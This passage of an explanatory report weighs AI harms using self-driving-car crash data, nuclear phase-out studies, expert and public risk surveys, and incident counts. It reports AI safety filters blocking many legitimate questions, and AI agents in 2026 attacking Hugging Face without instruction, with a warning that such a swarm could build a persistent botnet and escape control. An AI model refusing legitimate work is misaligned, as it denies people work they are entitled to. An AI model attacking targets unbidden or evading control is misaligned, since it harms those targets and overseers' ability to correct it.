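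Authorities can also restrict a tool, as New York City did in January 2023 when it blocked ChatGPT in its public schools. The city reversed the decision about four months later. It is unclear whether the block hurt pupils overall, because some lost a useful tutor for a few months, while others may have learned more by doing their own homework. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues argue that alarmed legislators may go further and pass rules that "chill or cancel beneficial innovation".

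Finally, the safeguards built into an AI system can refuse legitimate requests. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) calls such measures "blunt instruments". In its example, a developer removes a model's knowledge of virology or filters out questions about it. This might hinder a bioterrorist, but it might also hinder students and scientists who want to fight disease.

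Nearly all the people a filter refuses can be honest users, even when the filter is fairly accurate. Suppose people ask a model a million questions about viruses, and ten come from would-be attackers. A filter that stops 90% of the attackers' questions and wrongly blocks 2% of the rest will block nine questions from attackers and about 20,000 from honest users. The filter may still be worthwhile, since a single attack could kill many people. But Bernardi and colleagues point out that some developers release models without safeguards, and that small teams can cheaply remove safeguards from models they have downloaded. A determined attacker may therefore find a way around the filter, while a student whose question is blocked may give up.

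The loss is smaller when people have an alternative. Hugging Face lost little time to the guardrails that hindered its defence in July 2026 if the Chinese model it used instead worked as well. A scientist whose employer permits only one system could lose much more.

### How people react when an algorithm makes a mistake

People sometimes distrust a system for reasons other than poor performance. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to make forecasts, such as how well business students would do, and found that a statistical model's forecasts were more accurate. Some participants first saw how the model's forecasts had turned out. All of them then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or on a person's.

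In experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants who had seen an algorithm at work were less likely to choose it over a person, even if they had seen it do better. The researchers concluded that people lose confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a human who makes the same mistake. A better system can therefore lose users because they have seen it fail occasionally.

Later experiments qualify this result. The same researchers reported in 2018 that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Logg, Minson and Moore found in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019) that ordinary people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Experienced forecasters relied less on algorithmic advice, which made their forecasts less accurate.

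These findings are consistent with each other if people trust an algorithm at first and lose that trust when they see it fail. They are also consistent with the automation bias of people who use AI incorrectly, since someone who never notices a chatbot's mistakes has no reason to become averse to it. But the experiments mostly involved forecasts with small sums at stake. They don't show how many patients would refuse an AI diagnosis, or how long passengers would avoid driverless taxis after a crash.

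### Self-driving cars now or near-perfect cars later

Self-driving cars provide some of the best figures for the formula. More than 37,000 people died on US roads in 2016. *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, by Kalra and Groves (2017) of the US research organisation RAND, describes a way to estimate how many lives an early or late introduction of self-driving cars would save. The model accounts for how quickly these cars improve, how quickly people replace their old cars, how much people drive and whether conventional cars also become safer.

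RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) presents two of the possible futures.

| | Early introduction | Late introduction |
|---|---|---|
| First sales to consumers | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at that point, compared with the average human driver | 10% safer | Nearly perfect |
| Time until these cars drive 80% of US miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

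In this comparison, waiting leads to 520,000 more deaths. Self-driving cars introduced later are much safer on their first day, but by then those introduced early have had 20 years to improve and replace human drivers. In the early scenario, self-driving cars are about 90% safer than human drivers by 2035.

Kalra and Groves examined 500 futures and found that introducing self-driving cars early saved more lives in the long term in all of them, and in the near term in most. *The Enemy of Good*, their main report, states the long-term result more cautiously, because in some conditions waiting led to about the same number of deaths. This happened when cars improved rapidly without widespread use, which the report considers implausible. RAND discloses that Kalra's husband was co-founder and president of a self-driving vehicle company, and says he had no influence on the research.

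Waymo's record is a reason to doubt that judgement. Waymo says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, which is less than a hundredth of 1% of the about 3.2 trillion miles Americans drive each year. Yet the company reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had. If other companies can also make large gains with small fleets, waiting causes fewer deaths than the two scenarios suggest, though according to the model it still saves no lives in the long run.

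Most of the delay since 2020 has also come from technical difficulty rather than fear. Robotaxis carry passengers in a few cities, but engineers have not managed to build a car that can drive itself in all conditions, so the public and regulators should not be blamed for all of the 520,000.

### What the crash records show

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is the latest peer-reviewed comparison that Waymo lists, and it comes from the company's own researchers. It covers 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025 and compares crashes from Waymo's legally required reports with police records for similar vehicles, roads and places. Waymo had significantly lower rates of crashes involving any injury, a deployed airbag, and a serious injury or death. The largest reduction was in collisions with other vehicles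 at intersections, where Waymo's rate of crashes with injuries was 96% lower (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). None of the 11 types of crash was significantly more common for Waymo.

*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, describes an independent study that reached a similar conclusion with a different method. The institute, which US insurers fund, removed duplicates and trivial bumps from the federal crash reports, leaving only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 64 of these crashes, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same places. Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

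The overall advantage ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, except in Austin, where Waymo's rate was 4% higher than people's, but the sample was small. Quartz (2026) also reports that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance, so a good record there doesn't guarantee a good one on a snowy country road.

The formula can be applied to Waymo, whose cars were in 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers, a difference of 3.1. If a rule kept the company from driving 100 million miles in a year and people drove those miles instead, there would be about 310 more of these crashes. If people took the bus, there would be fewer extra crashes, or possibly none. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) cites a transport researcher's finding that drivers die at ten times the rate of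 people on public transport.

Streetsblog also reports that Waymo's cars spend nearly 15% more time driving empty than Uber and Lyft cars do. Even if this added 15% to the distance driven for each trip, an 82% reduction per mile would still be a reduction of about 79% per trip.

Nobody can yet do the same calculation for deaths, the measure Kalra and Groves used. At a national rate of about 37,000 deaths in 3.2 trillion miles, human drivers would have around three deaths in 271.3 million miles. With so few expected, chance could easily hide a large difference, and Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistical test of fatal crashes.

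Waymo's results are also weak evidence about other developers' cars. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a test track. The system showed only 6 of the 14 driving skills tested and crashed about three times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as the average human driver. A rule that kept this system off public roads would prevent far more harm than it caused. Kalra and Groves compared early and late release dates for cars already safer than human drivers, so their result doesn't support releasing cars that aren't.

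### One accident and the end of Cruise

Kalra warned in 2017 that the numbers alone could be misleading, because a "major backlash" after one crash might stop the whole industry. If an early launch risked a backlash that ended self-driving for good before the cars had saved anyone, and a late launch carried no such risk, waiting would save more lives on average only if the chance of the backlash were above 47%. At 47%, launching early would save an average of 53% of 1.1 million lives, or about 580,000, the same as waiting.

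Six years after her warning, on 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and fled. The impact threw the pedestrian in front of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a company mostly owned by General Motors (GM), and the taxi hit her too. According to Cruise, the taxi then classified the crash as a side impact and pulled forward about 20 feet, dragging her.

Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars, only partly because of the crash. KQED reported that the department called the vehicles unsafe and said Cruise had "misrepresented" safety information. The department also claimed that Cruise had not been forthcoming about the dragging, according to Mission Local (2023). CalMatters (2023) reports that a second state regulator suspended Cruise's right to carry passengers without a driver, though it had approved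 a round-the-clock taxi service only that August. Cruise then halted its driverless service nationwide.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. Fortune (2024) reports that the firm found no intention to deceive regulators but judged the first disclosures inadequate. It blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, among other failings. Smith (2024), a law professor, points out that Cruise and GM were both clients of the firm, and that its report does not cover GM's internal discussions.

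Those discussions matter because GM ended the service. In December 2024 it stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. The accident and its handling had already halted the service, damaged Cruise's reputation and given its rival a long lead, but a more patient owner might have restarted the service. A more open company might also have kept its permit, or regained it sooner.

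Waymo kept operating in San Francisco, and by June 2026 its cars had driven more than 82 million driverless miles in the Bay Area, including those from before the accident. The public lost less than Cruise did, because people who would have used Cruise could often take a Waymo instead.

We don't know whether the end of Cruise led to more injuries or fewer. IIHS identified 50 crashes involving Cruise between 2021 and 2024 that a person would normally report to the police, but the company did not publish the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does not need mileage because it compares the mix of crash types across all companies that report to the federal government. This method shows how driverless crashes differ from human ones, but not how often they happen.

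### Nuclear power after Fukushima

An accident can set back a whole industry, as happened to nuclear power after a tsunami wrecked Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011. Japan gradually shut down its other reactors and burned imported fossil fuels instead, which raised electricity prices, especially in regions that had relied most on nuclear power. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi used these regional differences to estimate how the higher prices affected deaths.

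They found that people used less electricity and more died in very cold weather, presumably because they heated their homes less. They estimated at least 1,280 extra deaths between 2011 and 2014 in the 21 cities they studied, more than their figure for deaths from the accident itself. The shutdown may still have prevented another accident, a possible benefit that belongs in the last term of the formula.

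Germany responded to the same accident by closing about half of its nuclear capacity within months and planning to close the rest. The 2019 working paper *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, by Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, used hourly records from power plants to estimate how the plants would have run without the closures. Coal replaced much of the lost electricity, and the paper estimated that the additional air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. It also found that the total cost of the phase-out was much larger than the benefits of avoiding nuclear waste and accidents, even on the highest estimates of those benefits.

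These studies show that fear of a technology can kill more people than the accident that caused the fear. But the comparison with AI is limited. Japan and Germany gave up reactors that had supplied power for decades, so researchers knew what the countries had lost and what replaced it. They can only guess at both for an AI tool that nobody has released. People who go without the tool may also have a much better alternative than coal, such as a competent doctor. And people can copy an AI model and use it for purposes its maker never considered, which they can't do with a reactor.

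### When caution helps adoption

The 2016 report of AI100, a long-running study of AI based at Stanford University, warned against approaching the technology mainly with "fear and suspicion". According to the report, this would slow development or drive it underground, and so hold back work on making AI safe. If so, too much fear of AI could leave society with less protection from its risks as well as fewer of its benefits.

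Defenders of restriction reply that people will not use a technology they have no reason to trust. Blumenthal and Fraade-Blanar (2020) argue that the public will expect automated vehicles to be at least as safe as conventional ones, which already have a "common, if imperfect, floor" of protection. Liu and colleagues think independent testing can improve public acceptance and consumer confidence. A test that delays a good car by six months could therefore make most people willing to ride in it sooner.

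An avoidable disaster can also hold back a technology more than a rule would. An opinion article in Just Security cites a statistical analysis that associates the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island with a 72% decline in reactor construction worldwide. Fear may not explain all of that decline, since US reactor orders had already fallen sharply before the accident as costs rose. The article warns of a similar "Chernobyl moment" for AI and recommends light but expert oversight to prevent one. It also warns that heavy-handed rules based on speculative fears would cripple innovation.

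The reply holds for a particular rule if it prevents more expected delay than it causes:

Reduction in the chance of a disaster × years of use lost after a disaster > years of delay caused by the rule

Suppose a disaster would stop a useful application for 20 years. A rule that lowers the chance of that disaster from 10% to 4% saves 1.2 years of use on average. The rule is worthwhile if it delays the application by less than that, even without counting the people the disaster would have hurt. If the rule lowers the chance only from 10% to 9%, it saves about ten weeks on average.

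But the reduction is usually unknown in advance, and supporters and opponents of a rule will estimate it differently. The Cruise case gives the reply some support, because regulators removed Cruise while its competitor Waymo kept growing in the same city, but nobody knows how Waymo would have done if Cruise had stayed. Some rules cause so little delay that the exact reduction hardly matters. IIHS, for example, wants better federal crash data, since companies must now report their crashes but not their mileage. Reporting both would take no cars off the road, and it would let outsiders see which companies' cars are safer than human drivers.

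## What experts, the public and incident records put first

Crash reports let outsiders compare driverless cars with human drivers. No similar record covers all the harms of AI, so most rankings come from asking people which risks worry them or how likely a disaster is. The answers depend on who responds, what period they consider and how the researchers word the question.

### The Delphi study of 24 risks

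Saeri and colleagues recruited 272 experts from 37 countries. Each expert needed at least two years' experience in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk. The researchers invited people from their own database, asked participants to suggest colleagues and let others nominate themselves. Of the 826 people whose invitations they could track, 163 completed the survey. The researchers acknowledge that people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried about AI than other experts. Also, 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America.

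The study ran in three rounds from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. For each risk, the experts spread 100 points over the five levels of harm. After the first round, they saw the panel's combined answers and anonymous comments, and could revise their own answers. Anonymity reduces the pressure to defer to a famous colleague, but seeing the combined answers could still start a small availability cascade.

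The experts considered two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations take no additional measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce them. The researchers deliberately kept the second description short, so experts may have imagined different policies. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual.

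| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% confidence interval | Chance with mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% | 5% to 10% |

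Average scores can mislead, but the estimated chances of catastrophe do not show which risk ranks first either. All five intervals overlap, including those for dangerous capabilities and false information, so the panel identified a leading group of risks but not their order.

The top item, "dangerous capabilities", also does little to show whether malfunction is worse than malicious use, because it covers abilities such as deception or designing weapons, which could cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident. Two other items separate these causes better. The experts put the chance of catastrophe at 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks, which require a person to use AI as a weapon, and at about 17% for misalignment. Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, told MIT's Sloan business school that weapons and cyberattacks ranked high because AI is particularly good at coding, recognising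 patterns and combining information.

Even assuming sensible precautions, the panel gave five risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm were each at 12%, while power centralisation and "inequality and unemployment" were each at 11%. Misalignment fell to 9%, slightly below inequality and unemployment. One expert explained that inequality is entrenched in economic and social systems, so measures aimed at AI leave much of the problem in place.

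Between the two scenarios, mitigation took about 10 percentage points off dangerous capabilities and 8 off misalignment. These drops do not reliably measure tractability, because a risk that starts higher has further to fall. Saeri and colleagues say they cannot separate the effect of a higher starting point from a belief that the measures would work. They also did not ask what any measure would cost.

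### What the experts counted as a catastrophe

A 21% chance of catastrophe covers any of the ten kinds of harm on MIT FutureTech's scale, not only a million deaths. The experts had to use the highest level that applied, so one kind of harm was enough to put a risk on the top level. Examples include a total surveillance state, a global democratic collapse and a breakdown of trust that leads to civil war.

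Labour disruption could therefore count as a catastrophe without killing anyone. If five million workers each lost $5,000 a year for four years, their combined loss would reach the $100 billion threshold. An expert who considered only sudden disasters would see almost no chance of unemployment causing a catastrophe, while one who added up lost pay might see a high chance. Experts were asked how likely each level of harm was "over the next 5 years", which allows either reading.

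Experts rated severity only in fields where they claimed expertise, so each risk also had a different group of judges: 125 for misalignment, 84 for weapons and cyberattacks, 66 for inequality and unemployment, and only 34 for environmental harm. A higher score may mean that the risk is worse, or that the people who study it are more pessimistic than other experts.

The researchers avoided this problem in another question by asking all the experts to choose the three risks that most concerned them. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by power centralisation with 23.5% and large-scale disinformation and influence with 22.1%. If everyone had chosen at random, each risk would have received 12.5%. The leading risk received only about twice that share, and nearly three-quarters of the experts did not choose it.

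Over-reliance and unsafe use, the closest item to incorrect use, ranked 8th on this list but only 20th by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that some risks stand out more to people outside the field, or that experts care about things the severity scale misses. The scale may also suit this harm badly, because an expert can easily picture a cyberattack that costs $100 billion, while hardly anyone pictures hundreds of millions of people each losing a few dollars to bad advice.

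The order also changes by industry. The panel judged health care highly vulnerable to over-reliance, loss of privacy and discrimination, and judged finance highly vulnerable to fraud and security flaws. A hospital could reasonably put over-reliance near the top of its list, wherever that risk ranks for society as a whole.

The last round ended in November 2025, before the public knew of the 2026 break-ins by AI agents, so the ratings for misalignment don't reflect the best evidence about it. One panellist had written that AI tools were not yet advanced enough to create their own goals. The attack on Hugging Face might have changed that expert's mind, or the expert might have seen it as an agent pursuing the goal it had been given.

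The experts also could not rate panic or lost benefits, because the MIT classification leaves them out. The closest item is "governance failure", but its definition covers only rules and oversight that fail to keep pace with AI, so an expert who feared that bad rules would keep a useful medical tool off the market could not record that concern.

### Forecasters on large disasters

*Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's summary of the Delphi results, notes that most established frameworks would call a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years "intolerable". Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks reach that level. If the estimates are right, acting on all 18 matters more than ranking them, so the estimates are worth checking against other forecasts.

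The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a May and June 2026 survey of AI experts, the public and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions). Respondents estimated the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62% among experts and 70% among superforecasters. Both groups thought that if such an event happened, there was a one-in-four chance it would happen by 2031 and an even chance it would happen by 2035.

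Multiplying these figures gives rough estimates for the shorter periods. The chance would be about 16% for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters by 2031, and 31% and 35% by 2035. The Delphi panel gave a 21.5% chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities alone by 2030. That is higher than either 2031 estimate, even though the panel's threshold for deaths was 20,000 times as high.

Part of the gap comes from the definitions, since a surveillance state or a slow loss of income could count in the Delphi study but probably not as an AI-driven event with a measured toll. Definitions explain less of the gap for weapons and cyberattacks, where the harm would usually be sudden and easy to see. The Delphi percentages are probably too high as forecasts of sudden disasters, but the order of the risks may still be sensible if the experts in each field overestimated by about the same amount.

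Forecasters also disagree with one another. In October 2025, the forecasting site Metaculus showed a 40% chance that an AI malfunction would cause at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage before 2032. That event is harder to bring about than the one in the 2026 survey and excludes deliberate attacks, yet the estimate is more than twice as high, so they can't both be right. Saeri and colleagues say their results agree with forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude, citing an earlier forecast on what appears to be the same question. An order of magnitude is a loose standard, because an estimate of 20% would meet it even if the true figure were 2%.

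In their written reasons, the forecasters most often expected a major event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and people deliberately turning AI into a weapon. Malfunction therefore shares first place here, which it does in none of the other surveys. Infrastructure errors fit the question well because they can kill 50 people in a day, while years of fraud might never count as one event.

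The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about catastrophes in which more than 10% of the world's population dies within five years. If AI progresses rapidly, the median expert puts the chance of AI causing such a catastrophe at 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. If progress is slow, the figure for 2030 is 0.08%. Someone who cares mainly about the next few years can accept these estimates and still rank such a catastrophe below fraud, unless they think the number of deaths outweighs the low probability.

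For malicious use, experts have forecast losses in dollars. If AI progress is slow, the median expert expects Americans to report $35 billion in online crime losses to the FBI in 2028 and $46 billion in 2031. If progress is rapid, the figures are $50 billion and $70 billion. The difference, $15 billion in 2028 and $24 billion in 2031, is a rough estimate of the harm faster AI progress would add, though AI would also cause some losses in the slow scenario.

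On the one question that touches on chilling, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, but this did not count because the company had already released them. Both groups estimated only how likely a restriction was, not whether it would do more good than harm.

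### What AI researchers worry about

University College London (UCL) asked AI researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) report the answers, received between 20 June and 22 July 2024, in *What are AI researchers worried about?* The team emailed 99,516 researchers who had recently published AI papers and analysed 4,260 completed surveys, or 4.3% of the number invited. The reported response rate is higher, at 7.6%, because it includes everyone who started the survey.

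The question had no time horizon and no list of options. Of the respondents, 3,718 wrote an answer, and the researchers assigned each answer to up to three of 51 categories.

| Category | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Public understanding of AI | 5.4% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Performance, such as made-up facts | 4.0% |
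| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |

Malicious use ranks first only because of how the team classified "misuse". They defined it as incorrect or inappropriate use, but their example, a worry that AI "can be misused in the wrong hands", sounds malicious. If all the "misuse" answers count as incorrect use, along with overuse (3.3%) and uncritical use (3.0%), that category rises to as much as 16.2% and ranks first. If they all count as malicious use, malicious use reaches about 20% and incorrect use falls to about 6%. Karanam, who coded most of the answers, writes that few respondents described specific cases, which left their intentions unclear. The survey therefore can't show which of the two harms worries researchers more.

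O'Donovan and colleagues present the low figure for existential risk as evidence that extinction gets too much attention. The figure is informative, but the category is narrow. Adding alignment and control brings it to about 7%, level with jobs. Because respondents named only one main worry, the figure also leaves out anyone who would have ranked extinction second.

AI Impacts, a research group, has asked researchers directly about extinction. Its *FAQ* lists surveys in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2023 survey reached 2,778 researchers who had contributed to major conferences and journals. Depending on the question's wording, 38% to 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

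This result is hard to reconcile with UCL's 3%. Anyone who ranked risks by expected harm and gave extinction a 10% chance would have to put it first. The question quoted by O'Donovan and colleagues has no end date, so some researchers may think the danger is too distant to worry about now. Others may have given a number because the survey required one, without believing it firmly enough to affect what they worry about. The two surveys also reached different people.

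Both samples have weaknesses. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, noted that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI and ethics. She also suspected that people who answer such emails tend to be junior or keen to make their views known. The same could be true of the few who answered UCL.

AI Impacts also asked how much concern various scenarios deserve, and the results look more like UCL's. Deepfakes came first, with 86% of researchers expressing concern, according to the news site DailyAI. More than 70% were concerned about the manipulation of public opinion and about engineered weapons. Respondents could express concern about every scenario, so these percentages do not show which they would address first.

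UCL's open question was the only one of these that let researchers name panic or lost benefits, and few did. About 5% mentioned hype, which mostly means exaggerated promises, though one of these respondents complained of people who see AI as "an evil in and of itself". Another 4% mentioned regulation, some saying there is too little and others that there is too much or that it is badly designed. Only 1% worried that progress might slow or stop. Researchers in companies were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about AI, and to name hype and jobs.

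### What the public worries about

UCL also gave its researchers a list of possible negative effects and let them tick as many as they liked, which changed the order of their concerns. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 77% chose misinformation, 65% the use of personal data without consent, 59% cybercrime and 47% reduced social interaction. When the same group had answered in their own words, only 0.9% named fraud and 1.2% security, although some who wrote about malicious use may have meant cybercrime. With a list, people also pick harms they accept as real but would not have thought of first.

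The list came from a 2023 survey of the British public by the Office for National Statistics, so the researchers' answers can be compared with the public's. The public had the same top three worries, followed by worse customer service. The groups differed much more on benefits. Among the public, 36% thought AI could not have a positive effect on people's lives, compared with less than 1% of researchers. O'Donovan and colleagues caution against reading the comparison too precisely, because their survey was international and the public one was British.

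Critics of extinction warnings often say the warnings distract people from harms already happening. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested that claim in three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the US and the UK, described in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*. Some participants read headlines presenting AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read about present problems such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits.

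The catastrophic headlines made people more afraid of catastrophe but left them just as alert to present harms. In every case, participants worried much more about present problems, such as biased decisions and job losses, than about humanity's survival. This counts against the idea that people fear dramatic, deadly risks most. Perhaps extinction by AI seems too abstract to cause the dread that a plane crash does.

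The experiments tested how a few headlines affect individual readers. Newspapers have limited space and parliaments have limited time, so discussion of extinction could still displace other subjects there even if readers can worry about both. Hoes and Gilardi published their results in April 2025, well before Jacob Coxon's warning reached 142 million views. A long campaign might affect people differently from a few headlines.

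In the more recent 2026 forecasting survey, the public sample put the chance of a major AI-driven event by 2050 at 35%, far below the experts' 62%. That the public expected fewer disasters than the experts did in early summer 2026 is hard to reconcile with a general panic, though the survey closed before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

### What incident records count

Records of actual harm don't rely on opinion, but each covers a different part of the field. The table compares four counts from the earlier sections.

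| Harm | What the record counts | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Labour disruption | US job cuts that employers blamed on AI, January to November 2026 | 142,393 |
| Malicious use | Complaints to the FBI that referred to AI, 2025 | 22,364 |
| Incorrect use | Court decisions involving content made up by AI, all years to November 2026 | 2,334 |
| Malfunction | Public incidents in Manifold Security's ledger of harmful agents, July 2025 to September 2026 | 59 |

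On these numbers, labour disruption comes first and malfunction a distant last. But one entry is a single job, while another may be an attack by 700 agents. The periods differ too, and so do the chances that a harm gets onto the record at all:

Recorded incidents = actual incidents × share that somebody notices × share of those that somebody reports

Suppose there are 1,000 malfunctions and 200 frauds in a year. If people notice 10% of the malfunctions and report a fifth of those, the record will contain 20 malfunctions. If they notice 90% of the frauds and report half of those, it will contain 90 frauds, so fraud will look more than four times as common as malfunction even though it is rarer.

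The real shares are unknown. Malfunctions can easily go unrecorded, and some victims of the 2026 break-ins learned of them only from the AI companies. Counts also depend on how hard people look. The number of known break-ins rose when the companies searched their old records, so the increase does not necessarily mean that agents had become more dangerous.

General databases, which cover all kinds of AI harm, depend heavily on the press. For example, *AI Predicted to Drive Sophisticated Cybersecurity Threats by 2026* (2025), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, records an article's prediction of AI-driven cyberattacks, not an actual attack. The monitor labels such entries "hazards", meaning harms that could plausibly occur, to separate them from incidents. Anyone who adds hazards and incidents together will count journalists' predictions as evidence that cyberattacks are increasing.

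These records rarely include jobs that firms never filled or tools that hospitals never bought, so low counts of chilling effects are almost no help in estimating their size.

### Which harm comes first in each source

None of these sources ranks the risks separately for the near term and the medium term. The Delphi study covers the period to 2030, the forecasts by cause run to 2050, and the UCL question has no end date.

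| Source | What comes first | Why the result differs |
|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues, severity | Dangerous capabilities, narrowly | Specialists rated their own fields, and ten kinds of harm could count as a catastrophe |
| Saeri and colleagues, top three concerns | Weapons and cyberattacks | All the experts chose from the same 24 risks |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Infrastructure errors and cyberattacks | Only an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage counted |
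| O'Donovan and colleagues, open question | Malicious use, or incorrect use if "misuse" belongs there | Researchers named one worry in their own words |
| O'Donovan and colleagues, list | Misinformation | Researchers could tick several harms |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Deepfakes | Researchers judged each scenario separately |
| British public, 2023 | Misinformation, use of data without consent and cybercrime | People chose from a list that included everyday harms |
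| University of Zurich | Present harms, such as bias and job losses | The comparison was with human extinction |
| Incident counts | Labour disruption | Each job cut counts as one entry, and many malfunctions go unreported |

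## The arguments over which harm comes first

Surveys show which harm people rank first but seldom why. Writers who publicly defend a ranking have to give reasons, and readers can test each premise.

### Malicious people first

In May 2023 the heads of leading AI companies signed a statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan replied the same month, in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), that people are the more immediate danger.

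One argument for expecting misuse first starts from the premise that a person with AI could do whatever a rogue AI could do. It also needs an unstated premise, that doing great harm alone takes a more capable AI system than helping a person do it, because the person supplies the motive and any missing skill. Its conclusion is that a "rogue human" is far more likely than a rogue AI to cause a given harm, and at a much earlier stage.

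Their rogue human may be a criminal, but he may also be negligent or reckless, in which case the harm would often count as incorrect use. They worry most about the people who control the technology and use it to gather power and wealth, including the industry leaders who signed the statement. The essay therefore supports ranking the risk from people above the risk from machines more than it supports ranking fraudsters and terrorists first.

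Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, disagrees with them about nearly everything else. In a 2023 essay on the website of his firm, a16z, he goes through five risks commonly attributed to AI and accepts only one, that AI will make it easier for bad people to do bad things. He thinks society can manage this risk, because nearly all of those things are already crimes and defenders can use AI too.

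Events have supported the order Lazar and colleagues predicted, but the interval was shorter than they expected. Anthropic detected the GTG-1002 espionage campaign in September 2025, and ten months later OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone telling them to.

That attack also provides the best reply to the argument, because a malfunction needs no motive. The number of deliberate attacks depends on how many people want to do harm, while the number of malfunctions depends on how much work people give to agents. As an invented example, if 1,000 attackers each make 50 attempts a year, there are 50,000 attempts. If agents carry out a billion tasks a day and one in a million goes badly wrong, there are 365,000 malfunctions a year, about seven times as many.

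Attackers, however, choose their targets for damage or profit, while most malfunctions hit whatever is within reach, so the typical attack may do more harm than the typical malfunction. But fear of punishment can deter attackers, and it offers no protection against a faulty AI agent. In an essay on the blog Windows on Theory, Barak imagines a North Korean intelligence officer who would risk a refusal from an American model but not detection, which could get him killed.

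### Malfunction first

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, supplies most of the case for putting malfunction first. In outline, it runs:

1. Agents have already attacked targets that nobody asked them to attack.
2. A group of agents with the same misalignment and greater capabilities could do catastrophic damage.
3. Capabilities are rising much faster than before, because AI does a growing share of the work of building AI.
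4. Beyond some point, people could not regain control.

He concludes that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That would be more than a hundred times the $1.4 billion threshold for a national-level event.

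Amodei calls the swarm a "fanatically devoted collective", but some of the agents refused to take part. That matters because a group is easier to stop when its members can refuse.

A paper published the same month gives the fourth premise its fullest support. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) names Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic among those behind it. They warn of an "intelligence explosion", which they define as a dramatic AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less (HotNews.ro, *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă*). AI systems would do research that leads to better AI systems, which would do the next round of research faster. A few thousand people now develop the most advanced models. According to InfoCom, a Greek technology site, the paper estimates that full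 automation could add the equivalent of millions of researchers.

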